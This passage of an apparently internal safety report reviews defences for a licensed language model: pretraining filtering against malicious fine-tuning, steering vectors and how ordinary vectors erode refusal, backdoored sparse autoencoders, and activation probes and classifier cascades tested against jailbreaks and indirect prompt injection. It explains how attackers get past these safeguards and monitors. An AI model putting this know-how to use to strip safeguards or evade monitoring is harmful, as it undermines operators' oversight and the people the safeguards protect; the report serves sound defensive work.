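O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that never learned the dangerous material would resist tampering better. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering out that material.

The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on dangerous biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed immediately. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could review the rest. It used an estimated 0.83% of the compute needed to train the model. The strongest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the first stage had flagged. These made up 8.4% of the total and included many harmless documents.

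The dangerous-biology test can overstate what a model knows, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no loss of general ability outside biology.

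The filtered models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as long as the post-training methods lasted. Harmless fine-tuning also did not restore the knowledge, although it had with circuit breaking.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps many, since each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect suitable training data to be a larger obstacle than computing time. The original research project spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much the difficulty of getting data would hinder an attacker.

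Filtering held up less well in a later test. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted the steps each protected model took to reach 60% on a test of dangerous biology at several training speeds. At the fastest speed, the model with circuit breaking took about 23 steps, the one with TAR took 66, and the strongly filtered one took 126. At the next speed down, the filtered model reached only 48% after 510 steps. The two studies may have used different versions of the test. In the later study, the filtered model scored 41% before any tampering, which suggests it could guess some of the answers. Filtering still outlasted the other two methods, but developers can't count on it lasting 10,000 steps.

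The most practical limit of filtering is that users can supply the information the model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions whose answers appeared in the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit of filtering. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from answering well this way and improved resistance to altered activations. No combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text used together. Adding false biology documents to the training data gave no clear improvement over filtering and often increased the model's score.

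All this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of fairly small models with no training in conversation. A larger model might infer more of the missing material from what remains.

### Why filtering did little in gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, with less effect. It removed some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as expected from its general ability.

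This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. The comparison mainly tests the effect of halving a large collection, and the remaining half may still contain most of the facts because textbooks and papers repeat one another. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly every relevant document, accepting the loss of many harmless ones. The two models in OpenAI's comparison may also have differed in other ways that affect biology.

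As the first section noted, filtering seems to work for whole technical fields but not for attitudes or narrow topics. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for technical fields because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, so removing those documents leaves a real gap. A model doesn't need precise facts to be rude or to attempt a harmful request, and it can pick up such behaviour from almost any text. It may also need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid. Two groups that filtered out toxic or harmful text found that their models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to attack with prompts.

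For narrow topics, a likely reason is that the data still covers the surrounding field. A model that knows virology well may be able to work out much of what a filter removed about one virus. Both explanations are hypotheses, since nobody has varied the topic's breadth while keeping the filter and the model the same.

### Theoretical limits

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make them harder to remove. Rosati and colleagues prove a more specific limit for defences that slow fine-tuning.

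Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. If the error curves sharply, a large step overshoots, so fine-tuning needs more, smaller steps. A defender can increase the curvature without changing what the model does. Take a model whose output is a × b × x, with a = 1 and b = 2. Setting a = 1,000 and b = 0.002 leaves every output unchanged, but a change of 0.001 in b now moves the output for x = 1 by 1 instead of 0.001. If the numbers are extreme enough, any step small enough to avoid overshooting is too small to have an effect.

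Their method, SpecDef, does this in selected layers of a language model. General test scores changed by at most about one percentage point. With a strong enough setting, every ordinary attempt at fine-tuning broke the model. Harmless fine-tuning broke it too, which removes one of the main reasons for publishing weights.

The defence is limited against an attacker who understands it. If the defender raises the largest stretching factor in any layer to M, the attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by making the model about k times larger. For M = 1,000,000 and k = 3, the factor falls to 100. If the defender squares M to 10¹², the attacker needs k = 6 to reach 100 again, so squaring the factor only roughly doubles the required model size. In an experiment on a 360-million-parameter model, undoing the strongest setting took about ten times as many parameters as the defended model had, and each training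 step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network between its weight matrices cannot greatly amplify a signal. It also assumes an attacker with full access to the weights, enough skill to recognise the defence and a budget for the larger model. Under these assumptions, slowing convergence cannot guarantee security by itself, although it could still prevent accidents and deter people with few resources. The proof does not show that filtered knowledge is easy to restore, because an attacker who can train faster still has to obtain the data.

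### Matching the method to the threat

| Threat | Most suitable method | Measured cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who can only send prompts | Circuit breaking, possibly with latent adversarial training | Small in Che and colleagues' tests of circuit breaking, though it can cause mistaken refusals | Anyone who can change the weights |
| Harmless fine-tuning by customers | Filtering, for dangerous knowledge | No measured loss outside biology | Refusals can still weaken, so every copy needs a test |
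| Malicious fine-tuning under the host's limits | Training against simulated tampering, tuned to those limits | Ranges from small to severe | Attacks unlike the simulated ones |
| Open release, with danger in a whole technical field | Filtering, with circuit breaking added | Under 1% of training compute for the classifier, and the loss of harmless documents | Supplied text combined with fine-tuning |
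| Open release, with danger in an attitude or narrow topic | None that has held up in outside tests | Not applicable | The developer should assume that the safeguard will fail |

For our company's hosted model, circuit breaking offers the best trade-off, provided the company measures mistaken refusals before and after applying it. TAR is hard to justify in its present form because it removes so much general ability. O'Brien and colleagues also left it out of their comparison because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate to run.

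Filtering the training data is the best available choice for dangerous technical knowledge, but it has to happen before pretraining. Our company licenses its model's weights, so it depends on the original developer to do the filtering. It should ask the developer which topics were filtered, what share of documents was removed, and how the model scored on those topics after someone tried to retrain it on them. The answers may be hard to get, because O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

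## Check and protect steering vectors

Our company cannot change what its licensed model learned in pretraining, but it chooses the steering vector, a control signal that makes the model more likely to refuse. Having this vector in place does not guarantee that it works, because it may be wrong for the model, another vector may cancel it, or somebody may replace it.

### Steering as a defence

Steering can protect against some attacks that refusal training does not cover. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides an instruction in material the model reads, such as an image on a web page. A refusal vector helps little because the hidden instruction may be harmless, such as an instruction to display an advertisement. In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked instead for a direction that separates following the user from following the hidden instruction. They recorded a model's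 activations as it gave each kind of answer and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds apart. At most layers, the probe was right nearly every time for images, video and audio.

The probe's score, w·h + b, is positive when the model is following the hidden instruction and negative when it is following the user. The defence subtracts just enough of w to bring the score down to a safe value:

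h' = h − αw, where α = max(0, (w·h + b + τ) / ‖w‖²)

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, and τ is a margin based on how far typical user-following activations lie from the boundary. Suppose ‖w‖ and τ are both 1. If the score is 2.6, then α = 3.6 and the new score is −1. If the score is already −1.5, α is zero and the activation doesn't change. A fixed strength would have to be large enough for the worst case, and Lu and colleagues found that too much strength spoiled the answer to the user's own question. They still use a fixed strength for the first token to start the answer in the right direction, then apply the formula to the rest.

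Several orthogonal directions separated the two behaviours, but some also made the model worse at its task, so the researchers searched for the mixture of these directions that made the correct answer to the user most probable. Without this search, accuracy under attack was 1.4 to 3.6 percentage points lower.

ARGUS checks the model before and after steering. A probe in the early layers detects hidden instructions, so that ordinary inputs pass through unaltered. A probe in the late layers checks whether the model is still following the hidden instruction after steering, and if so the software replaces the answer with a refusal. On images, the model correctly carried out 0.1% of hidden instructions, down from 25.1% without the defence. Accuracy on the user's question rose from 30.9% to 46.3%, close to the 49.6% it reached without an attack. The whole defence added 3 to 6 milliseconds per input.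 Without the final check, 4.3% of the image attacks still succeeded.

Computing the strength for each token added little to these results. With a fixed strength, accuracy under attack fell from 46.3% to 45.9% on images and from 58.0% to 57.2% on audio, and rose from 37.8% to 38.0% on video. The attacker in these tests had no access to the weights, and each test used one hidden instruction, always of the same kind, so the results are weak evidence about an attacker who studies the defence.

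For harmful requests, Wang and colleagues found a larger benefit from varying the steering strength with the input. Fixing the strength in their own method lowered the share of harmful prompts that their three models handled safely by 1.0 to 4.8 points. The fixed vector that raised Llama's safe handling to 87.1% scored only 85.0% on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, while their risk-scaled method scored 96.0%. Steering can also make a fairly safe model less safe. Without steering, Qwen3-8B safely handled 83.3% of prompts that combined several kinds of harm, and four of the nine existing methods they tested lowered that figure. Even their own method needs calibrating for each model. On ordinary test questions, it never intervened with Qwen3-8B but intervened on 3.8% of inputs with Llama and 16.2% with Gemma.

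### How an ordinary vector weakens refusal

Operators also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as making them more open or less flattering. Li and colleagues audited the side effects of this steering. They built vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Each vector was the average difference in activations between multiple-choice answers that showed the trait and answers that showed its opposite. They applied the vectors at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 to six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then sent the models harmful requests, both plain and reworded with two simple, published prompt attacks.

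On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 points. With the prompt attacks, some vectors raised it by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50. Scores on two tests of general knowledge usually changed by less than five points, so an operator who tested only the model's capabilities could miss the damage to its safety.

A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how steering towards it would affect a model's resistance to attack. Sycophancy unsurprisingly made models easier to attack, but so did confidence in being a capable text model. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems made models harder to attack, as did steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, but the latter also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. A lower attack success rate is therefore not a sufficient reason to adopt a vector.

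Li and colleagues attribute these effects to overlap with the refusal direction. They measured the overlap by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. For each vector, they also calculated how fast the attack success rate (ASR) rose with strength:

ASR slope = (ASR at strength 1.5 − ASR at strength −1.5) / 3

They then fitted a straight line for each model to predict the ASR slope from the cosine. The table gives R², the share of the variation between vectors that the line accounts for. The last column gives the line's steepness under the first attack.

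| Model | R², plain requests | R², first attack | R², second attack | Steepness, first attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 | −36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 | −82.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | −125.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 | −180.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −193.4 |

For the largest model, a cosine lower by 0.1 was associated with an extra rise of about 19 points in the attack success rate per unit of steering strength. The smallest model followed the same pattern in two conditions but not under the first attack, probably because steering changed its attack success rate by only 1.4 points on average under that attack, compared with 20.6 points for the 14-billion-parameter model.

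Each line is fitted to only nine vectors, so its exact slope is uncertain. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. Within the Qwen family, this holds under both attacks but not on plain requests, where the slope stayed between −20 and −29 at every size. Another paper, *Steering Externalities*, supports the general explanation. It found that its compliance and formatting vectors caused harm in a similar way, by moving the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. In some cases this raised the success rate of prompt attacks to nearly 99%.

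### Removing the overlap

A steering vector v of length 4 whose cosine with the refusal direction is −0.3 has a component of 4 × (−0.3) = −1.2 along that direction. Adding v at strength 1.5 lowers each activation's component along that direction by 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8.

This can undo a safeguard that is working as designed. In the first section's example, a protective vector raised an activation along the refusal direction by 2.5. If an engineer adds v at the same layer to change the model's tone, the net rise is only 0.7. The protective vector still has the right values and strength, so inspecting its settings would not reveal the problem.

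The obvious repair is to subtract the overlapping part. If r is the refusal direction with length 1, the corrected vector is

v⊥ = v − (v·r)r

Draw the refusal direction as the first axis, and v becomes (−1.2, 3.82). Subtraction leaves (0, 3.82). The new vector is slightly shorter than the old one, so an operator may rescale it to length 4, which gives (0, 4). At strength 1.5, the three versions have these effects:

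| Version | Change along the refusal direction | Change at right angles to it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.8 | 5.72 |
| Overlap removed | 0 | 5.72 |
| Overlap removed, then rescaled | 0 | 6.00 |

Rescaling makes the remaining part only about 5% stronger here, but the increase would be large for a vector that mostly opposed refusal, so the operator should test the rescaled version.

When Li and colleagues removed the overlap without rescaling, the average change in attack success rate shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model under the first attack, the change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. They suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, so removing one leaves the rest, and that later layers may recreate the removed component.

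In the regressions, overlap with the measured refusal direction predicted very well which vectors would do harm, yet removing the overlap prevented only a small part of the harm. The overlap seems to be a good marker of a wider interference. An operator can therefore use the cosine to flag suspicious vectors, but a vector with a cosine near zero may still be harmful.

### Learning which direction to remove

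Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, stopped assuming that the known refusal direction was the right one to remove. Their method, CAST, searches for a separate direction for each steering vector. (An unrelated older method of the same name is the one that made Llama less safe in the comparison by Wang and colleagues.) CAST subtracts the learned direction r in the same way as above and rescales the result. It chooses r to

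minimise L_safety, subject to L_effect ≤ ε_e and L_refusal ≤ ε_f

L_safety measures how far steering lowers the probability of words typical of a refusal, such as "cannot", at the start of an answer to a harmful request. Each word contributes p × ln(p/q), where p is its probability in the unsteered model and q its probability in the steered one. If steering cuts the probability from 0.8 to 0.4, the contribution is 0.55. If steering raises it to 0.9, the contribution is −0.09. The search can therefore lower the total further by making refusal more likely than it was without steering.

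The two limits stop the search from simply producing a model that refuses everything. L_effect measures how far the corrected vector's answers depart from the original vector's on prompts that bring out the trait. L_refusal measures any increase in refusal words on harmless requests, and Li and Kasneci set its limit, ε_f, to zero. During the search, they minimise a single total:

L_safety + λ_e(L_effect − ε_e) + λ_f(L_refusal − ε_f)

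Each λ is a penalty that grows while its limit is broken and shrinks while the limit is met. The search took about 90 minutes on one GPU for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it did not change the model's weights.

They tested vectors for power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, and confidence as a text model. The table shows the attack success rate at strength 1, averaged over the three vectors and seven conditions: plain requests and six prompt attacks, three of which they had not used in the search. The worst single result is in brackets.

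| Version | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| CAST | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the known refusal direction barely helped on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it undid almost half of the average damage on the larger one. CAST brought both Qwen models below their unsteered rates and Llama close to its own. With CAST, the vectors' intended change in behaviour averaged 105% of the original on the smaller Qwen model, 113% on Llama and 88% on the larger Qwen model.

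Refusals of ordinary harmless requests hardly changed. Refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose by up to about four points compared with the original vector. The limits were necessary to keep mistaken refusals this low. For one Llama vector, dropping both limits brought the attack success rate slightly below the unsteered level but raised mistaken refusals by 50 points.

An operator can also choose how much of the trait to give up for safety. With the power-seeking vector on the larger Qwen model, the tightest limit on L_effect kept 1.52 points of the original 1.64-point behaviour change, measured on a ten-point scale, and left the attack success rate 2.7 points below the unsteered level. A limit ten times looser was clearly a worse choice, because it lowered the rate by only another 1.3 points and cut the behaviour change to 0.65.

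Li and Kasneci report that, averaged over the three vectors, no attack success rate ended more than 4.6 points above the unsteered rate. But the corrected version of Llama's vector for accepting correction, at strength 1.5, still raised the success rate by 12.5 points under one attack and by 7.1 points on plain requests. This is a large improvement on the original vector, which raised the rates by 47.2 and 43.7 points, but the corrected vector would still fail a strict test. Part of the reason may be that the search only used strengths of 0.5 or less.

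A correction for one vector does not carry over well to another. When Li and Kasneci averaged the three learned directions and removed the result from a sycophancy vector on the smaller Qwen model, the rise in attack success rate fell from 10.6 points to 4.7. A search run specifically for that vector brought the rate 5.5 points below the unsteered level. The method is also not guaranteed to find the best direction, and the evidence covers three models of moderate size and one way of building vectors. CAST is the best available repair for a vector that an operator wants to keep, but the repaired vector needs the same tests as any new one.

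### What to test before a vector goes live

The company should first ask whether it needs the vector. Li and colleagues cite researchers who question whether steering has any advantage over a written instruction in the prompt. If an instruction produces the desired tone, the company has one fewer control signal to protect, although it should test the instruction too.

If it does want the vector, no purpose is too trivial for a safety test. One of Li and Kasneci's vectors only made answers shorter, and it raised the average attack success rate on the smaller Qwen model by 8 points. The company should run five sets of prompts with and without the vector:

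- plain harmful requests;
- the same requests with several kinds of prompt attack;
- ordinary harmless requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous;
- prompts that show whether the vector has its intended effect;
- a general test of ability.

The tests should cover the highest and lowest strengths that the settings permit, because steering in either direction can weaken safety. In the audit, reversing a vector's sign roughly reversed its effect on safety, but Llama 3.1 was an exception under one prompt attack. Its attack success rate rose by 29.9 points on average at strength 1.5 and by 23.6 points at −1.5.

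The company also has to decide in advance what result would block a release. It might require that no combination of vector, strength and attack raise the attack success rate by more than two percentage points. A test with few requests can't reliably detect a change that small. With 100 requests and a true rate of 10%, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about three points. Reducing that to one point takes about 1,000 requests. The rule should apply to the worst result as well as the average, as the example of Llama's vector for accepting correction illustrates.

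Any later change to the steering calls for new tests:

| Change | What may go wrong | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New or recomputed vector | It interferes with refusal | All five sets |
| New strength or sign | Side effects grow, or appear for the first time | All five sets at the new extreme |
| New layer or token positions | The vector no longer suits the activations it meets | All five sets |
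| Second vector on the same model | The two shifts cancel or add up | All five sets with both vectors active |
| New model weights | The directions have moved | All five sets, after recomputing the vector |
| New inference code | The code skips the addition or applies it twice | A measurement of the shift, and a short set of harmful requests |

### Control who can change the settings

A tested vector gives no protection if someone can replace it unnoticed. CAST has the same weakness, because anyone with write access to the settings can restore the original vector. The company should therefore approve a vector, its layer, its strength and the token positions it acts on as one package for a named version of the model.

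Few people need to write to that package. An engineer who works on tone can choose from a list of approved vectors and adjust their strength within the tested range. Changing the protective vector or widening a range should require two people. Customers should not be able to supply their own vectors. To enforce these rules, the inference code can reject any value outside the approved range and stop at startup if the protective vector is missing.

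The company should also sign each approved package. Before loading a package, the servers can then use the signature to check who approved it and that nobody has altered it since the tests. A signature does not show that the vector is safe, so the company should sign a package only after it passes the tests.

Finally, the servers should log the steering they applied to each request, because a fault in the code could skip the addition even when the settings give a strength of 2.5. The code can check this by comparing the activation before and after steering. For a single fixed vector, the difference should equal αv, apart from rounding. For a defence like ARGUS, where the strength changes from token to token, the log should include the probe's scores, the resulting strengths and whether the final check replaced the answer. An unusual run of zeros would then be visible. The logs don't need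 the text of the conversation, and they should be stored on a separate machine that the people who edit the settings cannot write to.

### Components from outside

Some operators steer with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separately trained component that translates activations into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. The operator can turn a feature up or down before the autoencoder translates the features back into activations. Good autoencoders are expensive to train, so many people download them. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* that a third-party sparse autoencoder can carry hidden behaviour while the model's weights stay unchanged.

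Checking the model's weights would therefore miss the problem. Ahlers and colleagues recommend that publishers sign their autoencoders and describe how they trained them. They also advise operators to test the model and autoencoder together, and to compare the answers with those from the model alone and from the model with a trusted autoencoder. The usual quality scores for autoencoders can't replace these tests, because they mostly measure how faithfully the autoencoder reproduces activations. The test prompts should also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as formatting, in case the hidden behaviour depends on one of them. Nobody has yet measured how well these precautions work.

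The same caution applies to a downloaded steering vector, but a vector is a single list of numbers that the company can recompute from its own examples and compare with the downloaded one. The company cannot easily do that with an autoencoder. The safest way to use a downloaded autoencoder is to run it only on recorded activations, for analysis, where it cannot alter an answer.

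## Test activation probes against attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks is a weak test of our company's probe, because a real attacker can reword a request after each block and keep whatever works. An attacker can also exploit any step from reading the activations to blocking the request, so our company has to test the whole system.

### From token scores to an alarm

A deployed probe produces a score at every token. Designers differ on which layers it should read. Kramár and colleagues use one layer from the middle of Gemini. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from every layer into one long vector. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, this probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, and versions that read fewer layers did worse. Reading every layer still takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a model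 with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Harmless text sometimes produces a high score at a single token, so the software smooths the scores before it compares them with the threshold. One way is a moving average:

m_t = 0.5 × s_t + 0.5 × m_(t−1)

Here s_t is the score at token t and m_t is the smoothed score. If the scores are 0, 4, 0, 0, the smoothed scores are 0, 2, 1, 0.5. If they are 0, 4, 4, 4, the smoothed scores are 0, 2, 3, 3.5. With a threshold of 2.5, the isolated spike is not flagged, but the sustained rise is flagged at its second token. Cunningham and colleagues average over 16 tokens in training, where much longer and much shorter windows did worse. In deployment they use a moving average, which requires storing only one number.

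The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses a small recurrent network that updates a fixed-size list of numbers at every token. Its score can therefore depend on something the user wrote much earlier, whereas in a moving average, earlier tokens soon have little effect.

Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by minimising a weighted error. Compared with a missed attack, a false positive counts ten times as much on ordinary traffic and less than half as much on harmless questions about computer security. These weights suit one model and one kind of traffic, and an update to the model can make the threshold wrong.

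Finally, a flag can block the answer or send the exchange to a stronger classifier. Large systems commonly do the second. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and then people.

### Why a good probe still needs a second stage

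Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The probe detects 90% of the harmful ones and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 90 exchanges and mistakenly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its flags are right. If the service blocked every flagged exchange, it would block about 111 harmless exchanges for each harmful one.

If a second classifier keeps 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the mistaken ones, 81 correct flags and about 200 mistaken ones remain, so 29% of the remaining flags are correct. The overall false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.02%, which is within our company's limit of 0.1%. However, the system misses 19 harmful exchanges instead of 10. The second classifier can be large and slow because it handles only about 1% of the traffic.

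The company has to measure the 2% on harmless exchanges that the probe has already flagged. These tend to look more dangerous than ordinary traffic, so a figure from ordinary traffic would probably be too optimistic.

### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's earlier system, with its separate input and output classifiers, could miss harm that was apparent only from reading the prompt and the answer together. The system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 judges the whole exchange. A linear probe monitors everything, and when its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too. The final score is

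0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

so the probe still contributes to the final decision. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, and a final threshold of 0 would let the exchange continue.

The researchers ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a trial alongside the existing safeguards. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so at most 0.05% of the traffic was both harmless and flagged.

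They also paid outsiders to attack it, with rewards of up to $35,000. The attackers had to find one method that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one such vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. No method worked on all eight questions. The table compares this system with three others from the same paper.

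| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Added compute, relative to the earlier system | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Published figures for *Constitutional Classifiers++* differ because they describe different rows of this table or use different baselines. The conference abstract by Cunningham and colleagues describes the third row, which has no probe, and gives a 5.4-fold reduction in compute, a 0.036% refusal rate and more than 560,000 attempts. The full paper's 40-fold reduction compares the last row with the second, since 150 / 3.5 is about 43.

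Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports about 1% extra compute relative to running the guarded model. The first generation added 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is 0.8%, so the 3.5% and 1% figures agree. The summary also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% for the original system to 0.05%. Compared with the newer version of that system in the table, the drop is only about a third, and the version without a probe refused slightly less often than the final one.

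The cost saving is well supported, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system were as vulnerable as the one in the third row, attackers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and almost half the time they would find one or none by chance. Even at the earlier system's rate, they would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The results also depend on who is attacking. Nobody in the paid programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against the third system, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

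During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through even if the classifiers worked. Testers should therefore attack the live service through every route customers can use, rather than a laboratory copy of the probe.

### Google's probes and very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the input, so they cannot catch an answer that turns harmful partway through. Long inputs were the hardest problem, because Gemini accepts about a million tokens and a harmful request may be one short passage in a huge body of code. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on long ones. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier.

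| Detector | Missed attacks in long inputs | Missed attacks spread over several turns | Missed attacks reworded by a model | Flagged harmless long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 20.9% | 38.5% | 82.1% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
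| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The plain average failed in the way the first section described, and learning to give some tokens more weight helped only a little. Using only the highest scores makes false alarms more likely on long inputs, because each additional token is another chance for one. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a very high score, an input of 900,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 59% of the time. The selected probe takes a weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest result, so a single high-scoring token is less likely to cause a false alarm.

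Training on long inputs also worked. An attention probe trained that way missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but the training cost 22 times as much. The researchers also trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the best result. The design affected results far more than the starting point did, so a developer with a small budget should compare designs first.

Their other remedy is a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts the probe's decision when the score is very low or very high, and otherwise sends the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini gave a lower error than either detector alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

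Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had reworded, even though that model got no feedback from the probe.

### Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe

Iris Cyber Probe, the recurrent probe that Alfano and colleagues described in November 2026, monitors Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and reads the user's messages and the model's work, including its reasoning and tool use. A language model divided more than 52,000 training conversations into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled over a million of them as harmful or harmless. These labels train the probe to score a harmful request high and the refusal that follows it low.

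The researchers compared the probe with text monitors, which are language models that read the conversation. They set each detector's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, and a text monitor based on the open-weight model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. The probe flagged 5.44% of the new harmless conversations.

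Part of the probe's lead may come from the labels. The same procedure labelled the training and test passages, so the probe had a million examples of that procedure's decisions, while Kimi K3 had a written policy and one attempt at each passage. On isolated requests, the probe did slightly worse than all three text monitors when the false-positive rate had to stay below 10%.

Most harmless conversations in the main test were harder to classify than everyday use. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. At that rate, the probe would wrongly flag about 5,600 of every million such sessions, so it would need a second stage before it could sensibly be used to block anything.

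With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on the same graphics processor as the model reduced the amount of text the system produced by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on its own processor reduced output by 0.6%.

### Why replayed attacks are weaker evidence

Alfano and colleagues also tested the probe on attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Without the probe, 8.27% of Shade's attempts against Beam had succeeded. The researchers replayed the successful ones and checked whether the probe flagged them by the end of the answer. On that basis, the estimated success rate fell to 0.56%. Most of the flags came before the answer began, which would have left time to block it.

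This shows that the probe flags many attacks that get past Beam's own refusals, but not how it would perform against Shade itself. Shade had no reason to keep the probe's score low and got no feedback on which attempts the probe would have caught. An attacker facing the live probe could drop wording that triggers it and build on wording that does not. The recordings already include successful attacks that the probe missed, which such an attacker could use as starting points. Without the probe, Shade succeeded on 77 of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test, and for 16 of those 77, at least one successful attack went unflagged.

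Repetition helps an attacker even without feedback. If each attempt independently had a 0.56% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. Repetition also helps the host, because repeated flags can expose the account and lead to a ban. A replay test doesn't measure either effect.

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested their own detector against inputs chosen with full knowledge of its layers, weights and thresholds. A version that read one layer failed to detect the attack in every case, and the full version, which combines several layers, failed in up to 58% of cases. The abstract reports more than 94% accuracy under attack, but a defender should rely on the results from the test aimed at the detector. Liu and colleagues conclude that attacks with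 full knowledge are effectively infeasible, partly because a more demanding version of their attack failed, but that conclusion is too strong given the 58% failure rate.

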